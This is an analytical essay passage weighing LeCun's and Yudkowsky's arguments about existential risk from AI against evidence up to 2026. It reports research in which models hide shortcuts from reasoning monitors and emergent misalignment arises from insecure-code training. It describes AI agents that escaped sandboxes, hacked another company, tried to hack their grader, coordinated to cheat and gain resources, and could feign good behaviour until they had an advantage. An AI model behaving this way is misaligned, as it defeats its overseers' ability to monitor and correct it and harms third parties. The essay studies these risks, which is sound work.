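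If this claim is right, LeCun was wrong to say in the Facebook debate that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". The developers could mean no harm, want a red barn, reward the AI for a red barn and check that the barn was red, and still have built an AI that wants something else. Russell replied at the time with the example of climate change, which no one designed as a threat to humanity.

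LeCun could answer that his objective-driven AI avoids the problem because engineers write its most important objectives. But he said in 2019 that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave. What that part learns is open to the same doubt as the ratings network in Byrnes's example.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think evolution is a bad comparison. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They therefore compare gradient descent to human learning, where the results are more predictable. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

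A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers do not choose the weights, only a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating the weights, both of which would easily fit into a strand of DNA. Another defender, S.K., pointed out in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that people raised to condemn sex outside marriage have it anyway.

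Barnett and his co-authors are right that training gives developers much finer control than evolution had, so evolution's failure is weak evidence that developers will fail. But the barn example does not depend on evolution. Gradient descent, however finely it adjusts the weights, cannot distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour throughout training. Developers would have to think of a situation in which the motives lead to different behaviour and train on that too, or find a way to identify the motive by examining the network's internals.

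In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a near match to human values could be disastrous. An AI that acts nice 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, and a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty could still make a bad future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he says that developers should instead try to build an AI that follows instructions safely, and that this leaves much more room for error. His reply seems the most promising way to resist the third claim, because it requires only that the AI reliably refuse to do certain things, whatever else it has picked up in training.

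### Is the theory testable?

The Mechanize essay's broader complaint is that Yudkowsky's theory makes too few testable predictions. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its developers never trained it for, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly talk from a chatbot is "just not very much evidence", since its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and his co-authors answer that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They call a theory that predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives "functionally unfalsifiable".

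The cookie example is less damaging to Yudkowsky's case than it looks. We trust the colleague because we have known many people and hardly any of them poison their co-workers, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligences.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a prediction about present systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI with strange drives would behave well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones. They list six kinds of misbehaviour that they think fit this pattern, including antisemitic rants from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these failings are rare and thoroughly human, since Hitler was human. S.K. answers that Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after its makers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect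 claims, and that almost no person would react that way to such an instruction.

Who is right about Grok may have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since, as one commenter on the repost said, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. But another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the strangeness of AI motives. They call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and evidence that training tends to produce fairly human motives would count against that.

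S.K. adds that nobody has caught an AI attempting a takeover partly because no existing AI could succeed. This is fair, but if good behaviour from today's AI counts for little, Yudkowsky's confidence has to come mostly from theory. The post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* supports Barnett and his co-authors on this point.

Yudkowsky's usual defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. In his TIME article he compared humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting any of the moves. But we know this because Stockfish has won so many games. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where it will be next week, which other people can check. Yudkowsky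 has offered fewer checkable predictions of this kind than he would need to justify his certainty.

Yudkowsky also does not deserve special credit for foreseeing that AIs would exploit badly chosen rewards. As a commenter on the repost noted, researchers reported an example in 1998, before MIRI existed. They had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but had not penalised it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

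### Only one try

Finally, Yudkowsky doesn't expect engineers to find and fix these faults. In TIME he wrote that people normally learn from their mistakes and try again, but can't with superintelligence "because you are dead". The book divides AI development into two periods. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first, while the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. Those ideas then have to work in the second, when the AI must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed.

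Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with people learning from experiments, just as a space agency can test every part of a probe on the ground for years and still have only one chance to land it. Critics often take him to be denying that people can learn this way, as a defender complains in the discussion of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

Barnett and his co-authors question whether there will be a sharp line between before and after. They expect AI to go through a long stage in which it resembles Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but too weak to conquer the world. They argue that some systems will resist control and lose, and that people will learn from this, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares have compared a slow rise in AI's abilities to raising baby dragons. They say that however slowly the dragons grow,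 once they are mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and his co-authors object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

Clara Collier made a related objection in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk. She thought its argument depended on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that it soon surpasses all of humanity. Max Harms of MIRI defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and Collier replied that their real disagreement was probably over whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. She claimed only that there was a strong argument that gradual progress might save us, and that the book had not properly answered it.

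Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* ties the idea of a first critical try to the first moment, if one ever comes, when AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Even slow progress could reach such a moment. An AI just short of it might also behave well for bad reasons. If it wants something its makers would not allow and can tell that it would lose a fight, its best option is to wait. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* lists this kind of deception separately from a fast takeoff as a reason why trial and error might not work, so LeCun's confidence in slow progress addresses only the worry about speed.

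But an AI that waits for the right moment to act has to be good at judging its chances. Clumsier systems would probably come first, and some would misbehave too early and get caught. By the time a more careful AI arrived, researchers would also have far more experience and more capable AI to help them. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely favourable review, says the book has almost nothing on whether any of this would make a difference. That omission is the biggest weakness in the case. There may well be a first attempt that people have to get right, but their chances depend on what they have learned by then.

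LeCun expects obedient AIs to police the rest, so he might also deny that the moment has to come. Yudkowsky uses the dragons to answer that objection too, because in his story they act together.

### How much has to be true

All four claims have to hold for everyone to die. If intelligence did bring benevolence, a superintelligence would be kind whatever its makers had done. If strange goals gave it no reason to seek resources or avoid being switched off, it might make its cubes and leave people alone. If training installed the intended goal, the outcome would depend on what people chose. If people could survive the first serious failures, they could repair the system, as LeCun proposes.

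The conclusion also needs strong versions of some of these claims. It requires that the AI not care about people at all, since a superintelligence that cared even slightly might spare them if doing so required almost none of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it not to care at all. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, so the AI would also have no practical reason to keep them.

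Some of these claims are worrying on their own. If training does not fix an AI's real goal, a bank or an army could come to depend on a system that pursues something nobody chose, which could do great harm even if the system were not superintelligent. Instrumental convergence becomes worrying once someone makes an ordinary mistake in setting an objective, because a capable system would have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Orthogonality alone should not worry anyone. The single-attempt claim is a reason to be careful, but it does not make failure likely.

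Suppose a reader is certain of orthogonality and gives each of the other three claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all of them hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. That is far below the near certainty in the book's title, but it would still be an excellent reason not to build the AI. LeCun can accept orthogonality and still reject the conclusion if any one of the other three claims is false. He mainly disputes the last, because he expects progress to be slow and early failures to be small enough to fix.

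## The factual disagreements and the evidence on each

LeCun's hope that engineers will fix AI's early failures depends on facts that nobody could check in April 2023. By December 2026, there was evidence on whether people get a warning and act on it, whether LLMs can lead to human-level AI, and whether AI systems do things that nobody designed them to do.

### Will there be a warning, and will developers stop?

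On 27 April 2023, in a thread addressed to the physicist Max Tegmark, LeCun compared safety work on superhuman AI to safety work on turbojets in 1920. Jet aircraft first flew in 1939, so an engineer in 1920 would have had nothing to test. LeCun added that a mistake need not be fatal. He told Tegmark that until somebody had a "semi credible design" they were "discussing the sex of angels", and that if nobody found a good way to make such systems safe, "we won't deploy them".

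Later that year LeCun gave a reason to expect this. He posted that alignment would be a process of gradual refinement, with "huge pressures" from customers and regulators to get rid of unaligned systems. Yudkowsky had much less faith in developers, so he wanted governments to impose a ban. The LessWrong reader had said the real disagreement was over how much warning there would be and whether companies would stop, and events in 2026 bear on both.

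That summer, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a program that uses an LLM to carry out long tasks on a computer. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) give a timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were active on the internet in June, and were hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incident was much worse than that account implied.

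So people did get the kind of survivable warning that LeCun had predicted. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But the public learned of the trouble more than two months after it started, and "we won't deploy them" would not have prevented it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the trouble came mainly from a research model that the company used only internally, so customers had no chance to reject it. Regulators following LeCun's advice would have missed it too, since he favours rules for released products and strongly opposes rules for research and development.

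The incident did change the mind of at least one important figure, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for a slowdown in September. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Second, he said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If he is right about the speed, the time between a warning and a disaster is shrinking.

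Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much. In his view, studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is very close to LeCun's point about turbojets, though LeCun calls Amodei deluded. They disagree about when there is something to test. Amodei thinks engineers have it now, and he wants time to test it.

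Two months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

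Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues, so it can make up most of the lost time.

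Lifland rated another Anthropic measure more highly: a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Because the wait recurs with every model, the delays add up. In his group's forecasting model, applying the wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which in the same forecasting model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with a lot of uncertainty, and nobody has yet observed the process they describe.

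The length of the delay may also understate what Anthropic did. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A short delay with many more people working on the problem could help more than a long one in which nobody does anything new.

Still, Anthropic slowed down slightly and did not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes people can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". LeCun made the same promise in 2023, but this time a company is behind it. The promise leaves the judgement about safety to people with strong reasons to continue. Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026) for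 *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* thought the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate a slowdown with China.

No accident forced the six-week delay, so it showed more restraint than a reader of Yudkowsky might have expected, though far less than LeCun's remark to Tegmark implied. It was also a fairly easy case, because Anthropic had not concluded that its next model was dangerous. Nobody yet knows what a developer with a rival three months behind would do if it had good evidence that its own best system was dangerous.

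### Can LLMs lead to human-level AI?

LeCun has another reason for thinking there is plenty of time, which is that he considers LLMs the wrong technology. In March 2023 he gave a short mathematical argument for this. LLMs are *auto-regressive*, meaning that each token they write (a word or part of a word) depends on those before it. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere wrong. Then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

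P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If *e* is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, or about two pages, the figure is 0.004%. So a model that is 99% reliable at each step would almost never finish a long piece of work correctly, and making it 99.9% reliable would only move the problem to longer answers.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the model writes its 1,000 tokens in ten blocks of 100, and a checker makes it rewrite any block found to be wrong. Each attempt at a block still succeeds only 37% of the time. If the checker accepts every correct block and misses one wrong block in a hundred, the whole answer is right about 84% of the time, but the model has to write about 2,700 tokens instead of 1,000. If the checker misses half the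 wrong blocks, the chance of success falls to about 0.2%. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor guide to tasks where checking is easy, though it is a fair warning about tasks where nobody can tell good work from bad.

His forecast has done badly in mathematics, where checking is easiest. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school-age mathematicians, taking up to three days on a problem. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, and mathematicians scored the answers.

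A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad within the contest's time limit, working in ordinary language rather than in Lean. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

Hours of written reasoning take far more than 1,000 tokens, so by LeCun's formula the 2025 results should have been almost impossible. He could reply that a system that proposes steps, tests them and tries again is no longer purely auto-regressive, and is closer to the kind of search-based system he has always recommended. That reply has some merit, but developers built these systems by adding checks and training in reasoning to LLMs, without having to replace them.

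In autumn 2023 LeCun posted that LLMs "really suck at planning, reasoning, logic, understanding the physical world". He was wrong about how long that would stay true of reasoning and logic. Solving Olympiad problems reveals little about whether a model understands the physical world, however, since a model could solve all of them and still be unable to work out how to load a dishwasher.

In his 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman, LeCun compared the amount of data an LLM and a child learn from. He said that an LLM learns from about 10^13 tokens of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read, while a child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes alone by the age of four. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks these figures. Four years of 16 waking hours a day at 20 megabytes a second comes to 1.7 × 10^15 bytes, so his arithmetic is right. But another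 estimate puts what the optic nerves carry at only about 2 megabytes a second. At two bytes per token, that cuts the child's advantage over the LLM from about 80 times to about 8. The useful information is probably much less still, because one moment of looking at a kitchen is so similar to the next.

The comparison shows that children learn about objects from something other than text, but not that a machine must learn the same way or that an LLM also trained on video couldn't learn about objects. LeCun expects a different design to learn about them better. AMI Labs is building world models for industry, as Constantin reported in October 2026, and factories are a good place to test LeCun's prediction.

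This question matters more to LeCun's position than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky never expected the LLMs of early 2023 to end the world by themselves, and if LLMs fail, his argument can still apply to whatever replaces them. LeCun's plan for safety, however, depends on objective-driven AI. If LLMs reach human level first, powerful AI will arrive without the guardrails he was counting on. Even if LLMs never understand the physical world, they may help researchers design a system that does, and according to Amodei they are already speeding up that kind of work.

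### Do AI systems do what nobody designed them to do?

LeCun wrote in 2023 that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over or destroy humanity, and that people would obviously design them not to. Yudkowsky thinks training can leave a system with aims nobody chose. No one has tested this on a superintelligence, but researchers can look for smaller-scale examples in current models.

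In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to them. In another version of the training, the users asked for insecure code for a class, and the effect went away.

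Nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people, so the training clearly affected behavior well beyond its subject. It is less clear that the result was alien. A programmer who secretly sabotages customers probably has other unpleasant opinions, and the version with the class suggests that the model had learned something like bad character rather than a habit of writing bad code. That fits the view of Barnett and his co-authors that training tends to produce fairly human motives, but it also means that training can produce bad human motives that developers did not intend.

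Training can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to monitor them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model programming tasks, on which it sometimes took shortcuts, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote these plans in its reasoning, where a second model could flag them. The researchers then added a penalty for flagged reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning but kept taking shortcuts.

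With the penalty in place, the model could improve its score either by taking fewer shortcuts or by saying less about them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with their red barn example, in which several motives would earn the same reward. LeCun could fairly reply that the researchers found the problem, published it and advised developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, which is how he says engineering works. But this problem makes the model's written reasoning less reliable for finding faults, and a company that applied such a penalty by accident might not notice.

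Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because a clever enough model might behave well in any test it recognised. Suppose a model did not sabotage safety monitoring when researchers tempted it to, but its developers had caught it trying to game its grading. A model clumsy enough to be caught doing that is probably not hiding a much larger plan without a slip, so its good behaviour in the sabotage test would deserve some weight.

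Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from the agents that escaped in 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and had hacked into companies.

LeCun blames the people who built those environments. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and he thinks many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. He has some support. An OpenAI safety researcher also named poor security as a main reason AI might do great harm, and the experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight and less panic. Tighter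 oversight still seems more than LeCun's "zero concerns" would justify.

OpenAI's first explanation was much like his. It treated the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Amodei gave a harsher description, writing that the agents attacked targets unrelated to the task that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

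The two explanations are compatible. The agents' behavior and weak sandboxes could both have contributed to the attack, and better sandboxes would presumably have kept the agents in. But LeCun's claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is incomplete if nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. It is true only in the sense that they were trying to succeed at their tasks, and that description also fits Russell's coffee robot. LeCun's own plan for AI safety relies on testing systems in sandboxes, so weak sandboxes are a problem for his plan too.

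Yudkowsky and colleagues stress the agents' group behavior. They say that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, chose leaders, pressured one another and looked into their own mortality, and that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Self-sacrifice is consistent with the theory that AIs will try to stay running, because the theory treats survival as a means to a goal, which an agent should give up when doing so serves the goal better. None of this behavior required the drive to dominate that LeCun says machines will lack.

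The cooperation is also weak evidence against LeCun's proposal that obedient "AI police" would stop rogue systems. It is weak because agents working for one company on the same tasks have more reason to help each other than systems from rival developers would.

The incidents of 2026 do not fully support Yudkowsky's theory either. The agents were clumsy enough for people to discover them, stop them and publish reports about them, as his critics had predicted for early misbehaviour. Amodei fears a group with the same motives and much greater ability. The incidents cannot settle whether developers will have changed those motives by the time such a group exists, since engineers can seal a sandbox without learning why the agents wanted to leave it.
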